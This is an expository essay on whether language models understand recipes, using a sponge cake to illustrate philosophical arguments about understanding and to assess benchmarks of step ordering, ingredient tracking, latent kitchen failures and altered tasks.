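The philosopher Ned Block countered that argument by imagining a machine whose tables hold a sensible reply to everything anybody might type, so no case is new to it. It would answer every question about sponge cakes perfectly, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence because it only looks things up.

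The tables would be impossibly large. At roughly one bit of information per character, there are about 2³⁰⁰ plausible messages of 300 characters, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Morris and colleagues estimate that a language model with 8 billion weights can store only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits. So an actual system that replies sensibly to all kinds of new messages can't be doing it by looking up whole replies. This doesn't refute Block, because his claim is about what intelligence is and doesn't require that anybody could build the machine.

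A model could much more realistically rely on a lookup table for a single cake. Suppose a sponge recipe has ten features a cook might change, such as the flour, the number of eggs and the size of the tin, and each has five possible settings. Only 40 recipes differ from the original in one feature, and the web could easily contain a discussion of each. There are 720 recipes that differ in two features, and nearly 10 million combinations in total. We therefore learn little about how a model got its answers by asking familiar questions about one change at a time. Questions about several changes at once are harder to answer from memory, but a model might still answer them by applying a separate rule of thumb to each feature. It would then go wrong mainly where the features interact, as the depth of the batter and the baking time do.

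In his Chinese Room argument, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions for answering messages in Chinese. The person works out replies by following rules rather than looking them up, and the replies are so good that people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. If the messages were about sponge cakes, the person would send sound advice on baking powder without knowing that it had anything to do with cake. Searle concluded that a computer that follows a program does not understand either.

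A common reply is that the person is only part of the room, and the whole room might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book and still understand no Chinese, and his critics replied that the person's head would then contain a second system that understands it. Chen and colleagues likewise allow that a system can understand something that none of its parts understands, and nobody expects a single weight in a language model to understand baking. The story also leaves open what is in the book. A book that lists replies resembles LOOK-UP, while one with rules for calculating when the cake will set resembles EQUATION, and people who care about what is inside a system have reason to treat the two differently.

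Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a different argument in 2020, which Reid and Vempala summarise as the claim that an AI trained only on linguistic form (text) cannot understand meaning. Bender and Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and then takes the place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks what to do with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never come across the things the words refer to. By the same reasoning, a model can learn that "fluffy" follows "until pale and" without learning anything about butter.

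Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus thought experiment is a poor guide to what they can do, though it could still be right about meaning. Ellie Pavlick replied in 2023 that research on language models was too young to settle the matter. Chen and colleagues report that some philosophers think the words in a model refer to real things because the people who wrote the training text were in contact with those things. For example, people wrote web pages about sunken cakes because real cakes had sunk. Similarly, people who have never met Napoleon can refer to him through a chain of other people's words.

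The argument from form also seems stronger for some parts of baking than for others. It may be hard to learn from text what creamed butter looks like. But a text can state completely that too much baking powder makes a cake sink, because that is a relation between events. Reid and Vempala make a similar point about algorithms, which a programming language can describe in full. A recipe combines relations that a writer can spell out with ingredients and actions that the reader must already know.

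### Whether understanding baking takes practice

Recipes leave out more than most cooks notice. In *An ethnography of reason*, Tenenberg (2025) filmed himself following a short recipe for a grilled cheese sandwich and wrote down what he did and thought. The recipe does not specify that the pan goes on a burner, how hot "medium" is on a particular cooker, or how to flip a sandwich. Tenenberg, who once cooked for a living, filled these gaps mostly without thinking. He held his hand over the pan to feel the heat and listened for the butter to sizzle.

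He began to think deliberately only when something looked wrong. He was using dense rye bread and two slices of cheese instead of one, and he realised the bread might burn before the cheese melted. He turned down the heat and covered the pan, although he worried the steam would make the bread soggy. The recipe called for the second slice of bread on top by then, but he left it off because it would have shielded the cheese from the heat under the lid. The cheese melted, and the bread came out only a little too dark on one side.

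Tenenberg presents this as evidence that skilled action comes from habit and the senses, and that comparing minds to computers hides this. He reports that the lid came to him as a single idea, out of years of solving similar problems. But this is one cook's account of one sandwich, written to support a view he already held. Somebody who has never made a grilled cheese sandwich can still follow his reason for using the lid. Practice helped him notice the problem and think of a solution quickly, but it is less clear that anyone needs practice to understand why the solution worked.

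Suppose a food chemist who has never baked knows the temperatures at which egg and starch set, and how sugar changes them. She can answer all three questions about the sponge, probably better than most bakers, but she won't know when to stop whisking butter and sugar. An experienced baker who never learned any chemistry stops at the right moment but may have no idea why it is right. By Hills's and Woodward's standards, the chemist understands why the cake rises, but by Ryle's she doesn't know how to bake it. The baker does know how, and if they can adjust the recipe reliably, they also understand some of why it works, even if they can't explain it.

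A language model is more like the chemist, though the chemist has at least seen starch thicken in a laboratory. The model's lack of hands doesn't settle whether it has know-how. A handout from De Anza College on the philosopher Paul Snowdon's discussion of know-how describes a cook who has often made Christmas pudding, until an explosion destroys all the sugar in the world. The cook still knows how to make the pudding but no longer can, so know-how can survive without the ability to act. This cook, unlike the model, has made the pudding before.

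It is unclear whether that history matters in itself. Practice may be part of understanding baking, or it may only be the usual way to acquire an understanding that someone could also get by reading. Chen and colleagues describe a similar choice about love. Experiencing love might be the only way to form an adequate idea of it, but the understanding might still consist in the idea and not in the experience. If the same is true of creamed butter, a model that somehow had the right idea would understand it, though it would be hard to explain how the model could have got that idea from text.

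### Connected knowledge and loose pieces

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) focus on how a model's knowledge fits together rather than on practice. Like many philosophers, they take understanding something to mean grasping the connections between its parts, and they distinguish three tiers of such understanding in language models.

In conceptual understanding, the lowest tier, a model connects different descriptions of the same thing through one internal representation. "Baking powder", the German "Backpulver" and "the white stuff that makes cakes rise" would all activate it. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model also connects concepts into facts, such as that self-raising flour contains baking powder, and can track changes, such as which ingredients are already in the bowl. In principled understanding, the highest tier,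 a model replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that explains them. One such rule is that the bubbles must set before they burst or the cake leaves the oven, which covers the extra baking powder, the single deep tin and the early removal.

Beckmann and Queloz support each tier with structures that researchers have found inside networks, such as a small model's internal record of the pieces on an Othello board. They argue that these findings make it increasingly hard to see language models as real-world versions of Block's machine, but they stress that simpler mechanisms remain in use alongside the sophisticated ones. A model might work out the baking time for a deep tin from a principle and take the oven temperature from a memorised phrase, and the wording would not show the difference. So it makes little sense to put a whole model on one tier, and a researcher has to ask which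 mechanism produced a given answer. Human bakers also combine principles with memorised numbers, although Beckmann and Queloz think that models rely on many different mechanisms in parallel in a way that people do not.

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is more doubtful that the knowledge in language models is connected. In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”, What Do I Mean By That?*, he imagines photographing small pieces of a world map, putting the pictures in a bag and forgetting the map. A person would assemble the pictures into a map again. His tentative impression is that a language model keeps them separate, and that it can link three or four to answer a question but would never notice that they don't all fit together.

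Wentworth's main evidence is that models writing mathematical proofs often define a symbol in one way and later use it in another, so the proof is inconsistent even though each part is consistent in itself. Somebody who wrote the proof from a single picture in their head would be unlikely to do this, so he infers that the models have no such picture. The equivalent in baking would be an answer that recommends one deep tin and, two paragraphs later, 25 minutes in the oven. Each piece of advice is right for some cake, but a reader with a causal model would see that they don't suit the same cake.

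Wentworth is not sure this is a difference in kind. He accepts that larger models put together larger consistent pieces, and he has little confidence in his own suggestion that people are better at noticing and repairing contradictions. Several readers objected that people are inconsistent too. One had played a computer game for dozens of hours before realising that two of his assumptions about it contradicted each other. Another pointed out that users restart and rewind conversations with chatbots, which exposes mistakes they would rarely see in a person.

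Wentworth reports impressions, not counts, so his post is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing how often it happens. One reader proposed measuring it by mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same symbols and asking a model to sort them out again. The test could also use the steps of two cake recipes.

### Degrees and kinds

Whether a chatbot understands a sponge recipe depends first on what "chatbot" and "recipe" refer to. Chen and colleagues recommend naming both the system and the thing it is supposed to understand. The system could be a model on its own or the same model with web search, which lets it read answers it would otherwise get wrong. The thing to be understood could be the quantities, the reasons for them, or the work of baking. The food chemist shows that a person can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

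Understanding also comes in degrees. A model that can predict the effect of two simultaneous changes understands the recipe better than one that can predict the effect of only one change at a time. Understanding can be deeper as well as broader. Chen and colleagues mention the view that Newton's laws give a deeper understanding of the planets than Kepler's laws do, because Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. Similarly, the fact that a cake sinks if it comes out early follows from the rule about setting and bursting, which follows from how gases contract and proteins set.

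However, having more of one kind of understanding does not give a model another kind. Suppose a model correctly answers nine out of ten questions about combined changes to a sponge recipe. Someone who defines understanding by performance would say that the model understands the sponge to that extent. Someone who requires a causal model inside the system would treat the score as indirect evidence and want to see how the model reached its answers. Someone who thinks that understanding a cake requires having baked or tasted one would deny that the model understands it, even if it answered all ten questions correctly.

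Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most when people use an AI system as a tool. A cook with a cake already in the oven needs to know whether the chatbot's advice still holds for plain flour, three eggs and an oven that runs hot, but can leave open whether the chatbot must have tasted cake to understand the recipe.

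## Testing the order of steps, the state of ingredients and unnoticed mistakes

Someone who understands a recipe should be able to tell which steps can be swapped, what state the butter is in when the flour is added, and which mistakes would let the cook finish but spoil the cake. Researchers have written tests for all three abilities.

### Turning a recipe into a graph

A recipe prints its steps in one order, but the cook doesn't always have to keep to it. The method for a plain sponge might have seven steps:

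1. Heat the oven.
2. Grease and line the tins.
3. Beat the butter and sugar.
4. Beat in the eggs.
5. Fold in the flour and baking powder.
6. Divide the batter between the tins.
7. Bake for 25 minutes.

These steps form a graph in which an arrow runs from one step to another whenever the second needs the result of the first. Arrows run from 3 to 4, from 4 to 5, from 5 to 6, from 2 to 6, and from both 1 and 6 to 7. One step must come before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Beating the butter and sugar (step 3) must therefore come before baking (step 7), because a path connects them through steps 4, 5 and 6. No path connects steps 2 and 3, so the cook can grease the tins before or after beating the butter.

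Paths in the graph connect 13 of the 21 pairs of steps, and the steps in the other 8 pairs can go in either order. Of the 5,040 possible orders, 24 are consistent with every arrow. The graph applies only to this recipe. In an all-in-one sponge, for example, everything goes into the bowl together, so steps 3 to 5 are a single step.

### Printed order and necessary order

*CAT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,840 yes-or-no questions about pairs of steps in 57 recipes from a collection that already had such graphs. Half the questions concern dependent pairs and half independent ones. In a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, for example, putting the cakes on a wire rack to cool (step 10) depends on first putting the dough on the baking tray (step 8).

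The score is a number called F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

For "yes" answers, P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and R is the share of real dependencies that it recognises. The researchers calculated F1 for "no" answers in the same way and averaged the two F1 scores. Guessing gives about 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 0.33.

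GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, scored 0.49. It recognised 92 per cent of the real dependencies but only 19 per cent of the independent pairs, so it answered "yes" to more than 85 per cent of the questions. Lal and colleagues suggest that models treat the printed order of steps as a sign that the order is necessary. A "yes" agrees with the printed order in all these questions, so a model that checked only that order would always answer "yes", even when asked whether the cook must grease the tins before beating the butter.

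A model that tended to answer "yes" whatever the question would produce similar figures, so the researchers also swapped the two independent steps in the recipe and asked the same question about the same step numbers. A model that relied only on printed order, or always answered "yes", would have given the same answer both times. GPT-4o gave the same answer in only 48 per cent of cases. It had wrongly answered "yes" for 81 per cent of these pairs before the swap, so it must have changed from "yes" to "no" for at least a third of the pairs. The content of the steps evidently affected its answers, though not reliably, so printed order can't be the whole explanation.

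Some of the questions may also have the wrong answers. In the paper's example of a swap, the new step 7 is to beat cream until it begins to thicken, and the new step 12 is to add sugar and beat until stiff peaks form. The answer key lists these as independent because the sugar supposedly goes into the dough. But stiff peaks form in cream, not dough, so a cook would probably say step 12 has to come after step 7. A model that knew how to whip cream would be marked wrong here, though this may be a slip in a single example.

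When Lal and colleagues asked for an explanation as well as an answer, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.70, and it correctly identified 57 per cent of the independent pairs. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.73. The explanation came after the answer, so the model couldn't have used it to work out the answer. The new prompt must have raised the score, perhaps because the words "why or why not" suggested that the answer could be "no". GPT-4o's weights were the same in both conditions, so its first score understated what it could do with the recipes.

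OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, later scored 0.80 and still did better on dependent pairs than on independent ones. Nobody appears to have published results on this test for models from 2025 or 2026.

Lal and colleagues also don't report how people do on the yes-or-no questions. The nearest human baseline comes from *ISO-Bench* (Sadana, Lal and Zhou, 2025), which replaced one of the steps with a still from a video of somebody cooking, repairing a car or doing another practical task. People scored 0.98 on a sample of 200 questions, while the best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.62. In 100 wrong explanations from GPT-4o and o3, 62 per cent of the errors were about causes and effects, while only 24 per cent came from misidentifying the step or the objects in the picture. These models are more than a year old.

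### Putting shuffled steps back in order

Other researchers shuffle all the steps of a recipe and ask the model to put them back in order. Anika and Miah (2025) did this with 1,700 recipes of six to eight steps in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*. Qwen3 8B, the best of the five small or older models they tested, put 71 per cent of the steps in the right position.

Counting positions can be harsh. If a model moves "heat the oven" from first place to just before the baking, the sponge recipe still works, although the cook has to wait. But only the last of the seven steps is now in its original position. A measure called Kendall's tau compares pairs of steps instead:

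$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here n is the number of steps, C is the number of pairs in the right order and D is the number in the wrong order. The sponge recipe with the late oven step has 16 pairs in the original order and 5 reversed, so it scores 11/21, or about 0.52. Qwen3 8B averaged 0.92, which is equivalent to about one reversed pair in a seven-step recipe.

Both measures still penalise harmless changes. Anika and Miah had a language model select recipes in which the order seemed strict, but in their own example, an apple and cheese casserole, the cook makes a batter and then puts apples in a buttered dish. Putting the apples in the dish first would work just as well, but a model that chose this order would be scored as having only half the steps in the right positions.

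The same problem affects the most recent results. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 6,885 procedures, including recipes, from the how-to website wikiHow. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order of steps most often, in 63 per cent of the procedures. Its score fell from 86.8 per cent for procedures with two steps to 33.1 per cent for those with nine or more.

A model that got every dependency in the sponge graph right, but chose at random among the 24 workable orders, would match the printed order only about 4 per cent of the time. A model that had also learned that recipes usually begin with the oven would do much better. The test therefore measures familiarity with how people write recipes as well as understanding of which steps depend on others.

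GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it wrote its own procedures. In 92.1 per cent of them, an automatic judge found no error that would prevent success. The judge, a small language model, agreed with the majority of human raters in 82.5 per cent of a sample. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol put many of the 37 per cent of shuffled procedures it failed to restore into an acceptable order, though nobody seems to have counted how many.

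In another StepBench test, where order matters less, Rahmani and colleagues replaced one step with a similar-looking step from another procedure in the same category and asked the model to find it. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 71.1 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 66.5 per cent. The models averaged 72 per cent on the food procedures, compared with about 58 per cent overall. An intruding step may be easier to notice in a recipe, or the models' training data may have included more recipes than other procedures.

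To check for memorisation, the researchers repeated the tests with 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026, after the release of 11 of the 12 models. Average scores for finding the wrong step hardly changed, so the models probably weren't relying on memorised pages. Scores for restoring the order fell by 8.3 percentage points. Memorisation may have helped with the older procedures, but the newer set also differed in other ways, such as having shorter descriptions of the goal.

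### What has become of the ingredients

The arrows in a graph show that adding the flour depends on the beaten eggs, butter and sugar, but they don't describe what is in the bowl. Recipes rarely describe it either. After step 3 of the sponge, the butter and sugar have become one pale, fluffy mixture that the recipe may never name.

*A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (Toyooka, Aizawa and Yamakata, 2025) tests whether models can follow such changes. The recipes come from the cooking programmes of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, and professional editors write them to a common standard. For 100 of these recipes, two people recorded every food item that existed after each step and which earlier items it came from. The models then had to answer three tasks without writing out any reasoning.

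| Task | Equivalent for the sponge | Score from guessing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing reference to an earlier step | "Divide the batter from step [?] between the tins" | 0.348 | 0.776 |
| Say whether an ingredient is still in its original state | Is the flour still untouched after step 4? | 0.5 | 0.812 |
| Find every item that now contains an ingredient | After step 4, which items contain sugar? | 0.193 | 0.883 |

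Because the guessing rates differ, the raw scores are hard to compare. One way to adjust for this is to calculate how much of the distance from guessing to a perfect score the model covered:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{guessing rate}}{1 - \text{guessing rate}}$$

GPT-4o's adjusted scores are 0.66, 0.62 and 0.86, in the order of the table, so the model was better at finding where an ingredient had gone than at identifying whether the cook had used it yet.

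The researchers also trained the openly available models a little further, on descriptions of the ingredients after each step in 60 of the recipes. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.224 to 0.708 on the first task. Its original score was below the guessing rate, which suggests it had trouble with the form of the task or with Japanese. It is unlikely to have learned how cooking works from 316 short examples, so it probably had some of the ability already. Qwen2.5-VL 72B, which also received a photograph of the finished dish, scored highest, with 0.919, 0.945 and 0.892 after the extra training.

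Two of its remaining mistakes involved removing or dividing ingredients. In one recipe, the cook discards the oil from a pan before making a sauce in the pan, but the model counted the oil as part of the sauce. In another, the cook sets aside some of a soy sauce marinade and puts fish in the rest. The model's answer included soy sauce in the portion set aside but not in the fish. Toyooka and colleagues think models have difficulty when part of an ingredient is removed from the recipe or used elsewhere in it. Two published mistakes are too few to show how common this is.

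### Mistakes that nothing stops

StepBench includes a procedure for turning plain flour into cake flour, which is softer, by replacing two tablespoons of each cup with cornstarch and sifting the mixture. The small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote a plan that involves sifting the flour repeatedly and storing it in an airtight container, but leaves out the cornstarch. A cook could easily carry out every step, but the result would still be plain flour.

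A latent failure is a mistake that spoils the result without stopping any later step. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) aims to measure such failures with a simulated kitchen that has 77 possible actions and 262 objects. Every action has conditions and effects. For example, the simulated cook needs an empty hand to pick something up and must open the fridge before taking out the eggs.

Six models received these rules and wrote complete plans for 100 dishes, which required about 27 different actions each on average. A program then carried out each plan line by line. It recorded an immediate failure whenever an action broke one of its conditions, and checked the food and appliances at the end for latent failures. A typical latent failure is cutting raw chicken on a board and then using the same board for salad. Nothing prevents the second action, but it contaminates the salad, and no later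 step can undo that.

Lu and colleagues also give the example of a cake without baking powder, but the checks in their published outline of the program cover only contaminated, uncooked or unwashed food and appliances left on. That cake would pass if the cook washed the eggs, baked the batter and switched off the oven. The results therefore concern hygiene and safety more than whether a dish turns out well, and they can't show whether a language model has anything like the causal model of the cake.

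The researchers tested each model with three prompts. With the plain prompt, the model wrote a plan once. With the checklist, it reviewed and corrected its plan once. With the third prompt, it had to predict each action's effects and look for hazards before writing the action down. The table gives the percentage of plans for each prompt, in that order.

| Model | Plans with no error: plain, checklist, prediction | Plans with latent failures: plain, checklist, prediction |
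|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13, 35, 54 | 56, 14, 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11, 44, 52 | 29, 16, 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17, 27, 24 | 32, 29, 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1, 2, 26 | 48, 42, 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1, 1, 1 | 46, 39, 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0, 1, 0 | 52, 46, 43 |

With the plain prompt, at most 17 per cent of any model's plans were free of errors, but many of the errors had little to do with food. Immediate failures were more common than latent ones for every model, and their main cause was losing track of the simulated cook's body, for example by picking up an egg while already holding a bowl. A person in a kitchen would notice that their hand was full without having to keep a record of it. The prompt stated that the cook can hold only one object at a time, but the models didn't apply this rule consistently over a long list of commands.

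Latent failures come closer to testing understanding, since the models had to identify a danger that the prompt didn't mention. But some of these failures depend on how the researchers set up the kitchen. For example, eggs start out dirty, so a plan can fail if the cook cracks one without washing it, as many home cooks do.

### What the checklist added

The checklist reduced GPT-5.4's latent failures from 56 per cent of plans to 14 per cent, without new training. The model probably already knew about the dangers but hadn't applied that knowledge, as with the stored but unused knowledge in the patent experiment. However, the experiment is weak evidence for this, because the checklist named the mistakes that the program was about to look for. It included checks that the cook had washed their hands between raw meat and ready-to-eat food, and that all the heat sources were off at the end. A model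 with no knowledge of food poisoning could have improved by following those instructions.

The kinds of failure that disappeared fit this explanation. With the plain prompt, 24 per cent of GPT-5.4's plans contained a latent failure that no later step could repair, such as contaminated food. Another 32 per cent contained only failures that the cook could still correct, such as a stove left on. With the checklist, the share of plans with only correctable failures fell to zero, while the share with an irreparable failure fell only to 14 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from mistakes that a reminder to switch things off would fix. Claude Opus 4.6 had hardly any plans with only correctable failures to begin with, which helps explain why it gained less.

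GPT-5.4's latent failures seem to have happened mainly because it didn't consider the hazards, at least when nobody had asked it to. Lu and colleagues instead attribute most latent failures to an inability to follow how contamination spreads from one object to another, but they also tested the two parts of their prediction prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Instructions to keep track of the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but barely changed latent failures, which went from 1.11 to 1.13. Instructions to look for hazards cut latent failures to 0.55.

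Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5 27B improved only a little when given much the same checklist of hazards, so using it must take some ability that GPT-5.4 and Claude had and these two largely lacked. Researchers could test whether that ability includes knowledge of the hazards themselves by asking the models to check their plans for mistakes without telling them which ones to look for. They could also score a mistake that the checklist leaves out, such as the missing baking powder.

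The results for the prediction prompt are harder to interpret because the reasoning settings changed along with the prompt. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort with the plain prompt and at high effort with the prediction prompt, and Claude could reason at length only with the prediction prompt. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra reasoning.

When the program reported the state of the kitchen to GPT-5.4 after every action, immediate failures almost disappeared, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98 per plan with one method and to 1.91 with another. The program reported at once that the cook's hand was full, but gave no warning about the contaminated salad.

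The experiments took place in March 2026, and there appear to be no results on the same tests for GPT-5.6 Sol or other models released since then. StepBench includes GPT-5.6 Sol, but no Claude model. Lu and colleagues also report no human baseline, so we don't know how many errors a good cook would make when writing out every movement for a simulated kitchen they couldn't see. Published recipes seldom mention washing hands or switching off the oven, because their writers expect readers to do so anyway. A model that followed a good cookbook too literally would therefore leave out these steps and fail the inspection.

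## Testing with altered recipes and unfamiliar versions of a task

Another way to test for understanding is to change a task so that it requires the same knowledge but no longer matches the familiar version. If a model scores 95 per cent on the familiar version and 70 per cent on the changed one, the 25-point drop may come from its reliance on stored text, but the changed version may also be harder.

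### Four ways to change a task

Testers can change a question's wording, its numbers or the rules that apply to it, or they can ask a model to use a concept it has just defined.

| What changes | Familiar question about the sponge | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | How much baking powder does the cake need? | How much of the white powder that makes cakes rise does it need? |
| Numbers | What are the quantities for 20 cm tins? | What are the quantities for 23 cm tins? |
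| Rules | When can the cook grease the tins? | When can the cook grease them if the baking powder gives off all its gas within a minute of getting wet? |
| Definition to use | What does "creaming" mean? | Does this all-in-one recipe involve creaming? |

A model that has stored only one page's wording may fail the reworded question. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorisation roughly as recall that usually survives only small changes of wording. They use "comprehension" for associations that also survive paraphrase, but they don't count these as reasoning. A model could link baking powder with rising under any name and still not know what six teaspoons would do.

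Changing the numbers prevents the model from reciting a stored answer, but the model may still have seen the procedure many times. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school maths problems of one type with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may have to reason to solve the next problem of that type, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

Changing a rule can make the familiar answer wrong. In the ordinary recipe, the cook can grease the tins at any time before filling them, but with the fast-acting powder, the tins have to be ready before the powder goes into the bowl. A model can't get that answer by repeating a stock phrase about greasing tins.

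### A known dish with a different ingredient

Replacing chicken with tofu in a stir-fry changes the steps as well as the ingredient list. The cook has to press the tofu, marinate it for less time and partly cook it in advance, as Antognini, Faltings and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assistive Recipe Editing through Critiquing*. They tested older recipe-writing models by adding an ingredient to the list and having the models write the instructions. Two used the new ingredient in only 33 and 41 per cent of recipes. One of these two wrote instructions for a rum and pineapple cocktail with kale in it when given a recipe for roasted cherry tomatoes and told to include kale.

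Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Recipe Generation*, tested whether models would also change the right steps. They chose 50 pairs of Chinese dishes that differ in one main ingredient, such as red-braised pork and red-braised crucian carp, and took 50 recipes for the first dish in each pair. The models had to adapt each of these 2,500 recipes to the second dish. For the carp, that meant removing the step of blanching the pork and adding one for making diagonal cuts in the fish.

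To decide which steps should change, the researchers compared how often each action appears in published recipes for the two dishes. If f_b is its frequency for the original dish and f_t its frequency for the new one, the rules were:

$$\text{remove if } f_b > 5f_t \text{ and } f_t < 0.01, \qquad \text{insert if } f_t > 5f_b \text{ and } f_t > 0.1$$

People with cooking experience judged the less clear cases. On average, each pair had 13.6 actions to remove and 8.8 to insert.

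The researchers trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on almost 1.5 million other recipes and tried four ways of using it to rewrite the test recipes. The best method scored an F1 of 17.5 per cent on the changed actions, or 28.6 per cent when similar wording also counted. It mentioned a newly added ingredient in 90.8 per cent of cases, so mentioning the ingredient was much easier than adapting the cooking to it.

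The F1 score probably understates how well the models did. The best method found about 35 per cent of the necessary changes, but only 13.5 per cent of its changes were on the list, because it rewrote most of each recipe. A cook who ignored the pork recipe and wrote a good carp recipe from scratch would lose marks for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues also had experienced cooks rewrite 50 of the recipes, and raters picked the best and worst version of each. On correctness, the share of "best" votes minus the share of "worst" votes was 82.5 points for the cooks and −7.3 for the highest-scoring model. The models were far behind the cooks, but GPT-2 is too old for this result to tell us much about current chatbots.

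### Agreement with a flavour map

Chen and Hayretci (2026), in *FLAVOURBENCH*, tested much newer models on choosing ingredients. Each of the 534 tasks offers eight ingredients and asks for three, either to replace an ingredient, to go with one, or to replace one within dietary and processing limits. A program called Epicure, which represents 1,790 ingredients as points in a mathematical space, gives each of the 56 possible choices a value u(a). The score for choice a is then

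$$s(a) = 100 \times \frac{u(a) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

The best choice therefore scores 100 and the worst scores 0. Choices that break a dietary or processing limit also score 0.

The 27 models' average scores ranged from 47.9 (Command R+) to 65.1 (Grok 4.6). Random choices would average about 31, so Grok 4.6 scored roughly halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The ranking at the top is uncertain because only 101 of the 351 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant.

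A perfect score would mean complete agreement with Epicure, which the researchers describe as a fixed reference and "not universal human taste". They no longer have the record of how this version of Epicure was trained. When they rescored the tasks with three public versions, each gave the same best answer as the original in only 28 to 38 per cent of tasks. The ranking of the models stayed similar, but an answer marked wrong on any one task may be the best answer under another version of Epicure.

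The test also covers only the choice of ingredients. Someone replacing the eggs in a sponge needs something that helps the batter set, and may have to change the mixing and baking time. A model could choose the three ingredients closest to egg on Epicure's map without accounting for any of this. FlavourBench also has no familiar version of each task for comparison, so it can't show how much a model depends on recipes it has seen before.

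### Sums in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) compared how GPT-4 and three other models of its time performed on familiar versions of 11 tasks and on versions that follow a different rule.

One of the tasks was adding two-digit numbers. In decimal arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, the answer is 100. The right-hand column adds up to nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. With the carried 1, the next column also adds up to nine, so we do the same again. Both versions need the same method of adding columns and carrying, but decimal sums are far more common in training text.

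Another task was to judge whether the first four moves of a chess game were legal. In the changed version, the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. A model that has learned how the pieces move should be able to judge the moves in either version, while one that relies on familiar openings should do worse after the swap.

GPT-4 consistently did substantially worse on the changed versions, although the models still did better than chance on most of them. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual rules. A drop in performance supports this conclusion only if the two versions are about equally hard and the model has correctly interpreted the new rule.

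To check the second condition, the researchers also asked much simpler questions about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18 is 20, because base 9 has no digit 9. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops started. A model that answers these correctly but fails the main task did not fail simply because it overlooked the instruction.

Such a check would also work for the fast-acting baking powder. The tester could first ask whether the powder still gives off gas five minutes after getting wet, then ask when to grease the tins.

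A test with changed rules should also report separate results for questions that have the same answer under both rules. Decimal and base-9 sums agree whenever no column adds up to 9 or more. This is true of about 24 per cent of random pairs of two-digit base-9 numbers, so a model that ignored the new rule and added in decimal would still get those questions right.

### Newer models and hidden causes

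Nobody appears to have published current models' scores on both versions of these tasks. The closest results are in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-5 and other models on a larger collection of problems that included the changed-base sums. In one part, the models had to identify the elements of each problem, such as what had changed and what it affected. On the sums, GPT-5 scored between 82 and 88 per cent, depending on the element. But a model can recognise that the base has changed and still add the numbers wrongly, so we can't tell from these scores whether the drop that Wu and colleagues found has disappeared.

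*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) objects that changing the base tests only part of what-if reasoning, because the model is told everything it needs. A harder question requires the model to work out an unseen cause first. Suppose a cook follows the sponge recipe exactly, and the cake rises in the oven but sinks on the counter. Would ten more minutes in the oven have saved it? The bubbles evidently didn't burst in the oven, so the middle was probably still soft when the cake came out, perhaps because the oven runs cool. More time would probably have helped.

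The paper compared the two kinds of question using problems based on school mathematics. GPT-4o got 93.1 per cent right when it only had to apply a change, but 68.6 per cent when it also had to infer something hidden. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 95.1 to 82.2 per cent, and the other six models also did worse. The second kind of question requires an extra step, so these drops are weak evidence of memorisation. But they show that a model may handle an announced change well and still have trouble working out why a cake went wrong.

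### Reworded exam questions

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) changed only the wording of questions. They took 100 questions on six subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test whose questions and answers are available online. GPT-4o rewrote each question twice, once as a paraphrase in entirely different words and once as an indirect version that described key people or things instead of naming them. Neither rewrite was supposed to change the correct answer.

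Six models from 2024 and 2025 then answered all three versions. On average, they got 61.5 per cent of the original questions right, 56.4 per cent of the paraphrases and 54.5 per cent of the indirect versions. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B dropped the most from the original to the indirect version, by 14.6 points each, or about 15 questions. Three other models dropped by between 3 and 6 points, which is only a few questions and could be chance.

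GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 58.8 per cent on the original questions, 67.7 per cent on the paraphrases and 59.4 per cent on the indirect versions. It may have reworded the questions in a way that suited it, or made some of them clearer. Either way, the paraphrases may not have been equally hard for every model. Using a different writer, or several, would have made the comparison fairer.

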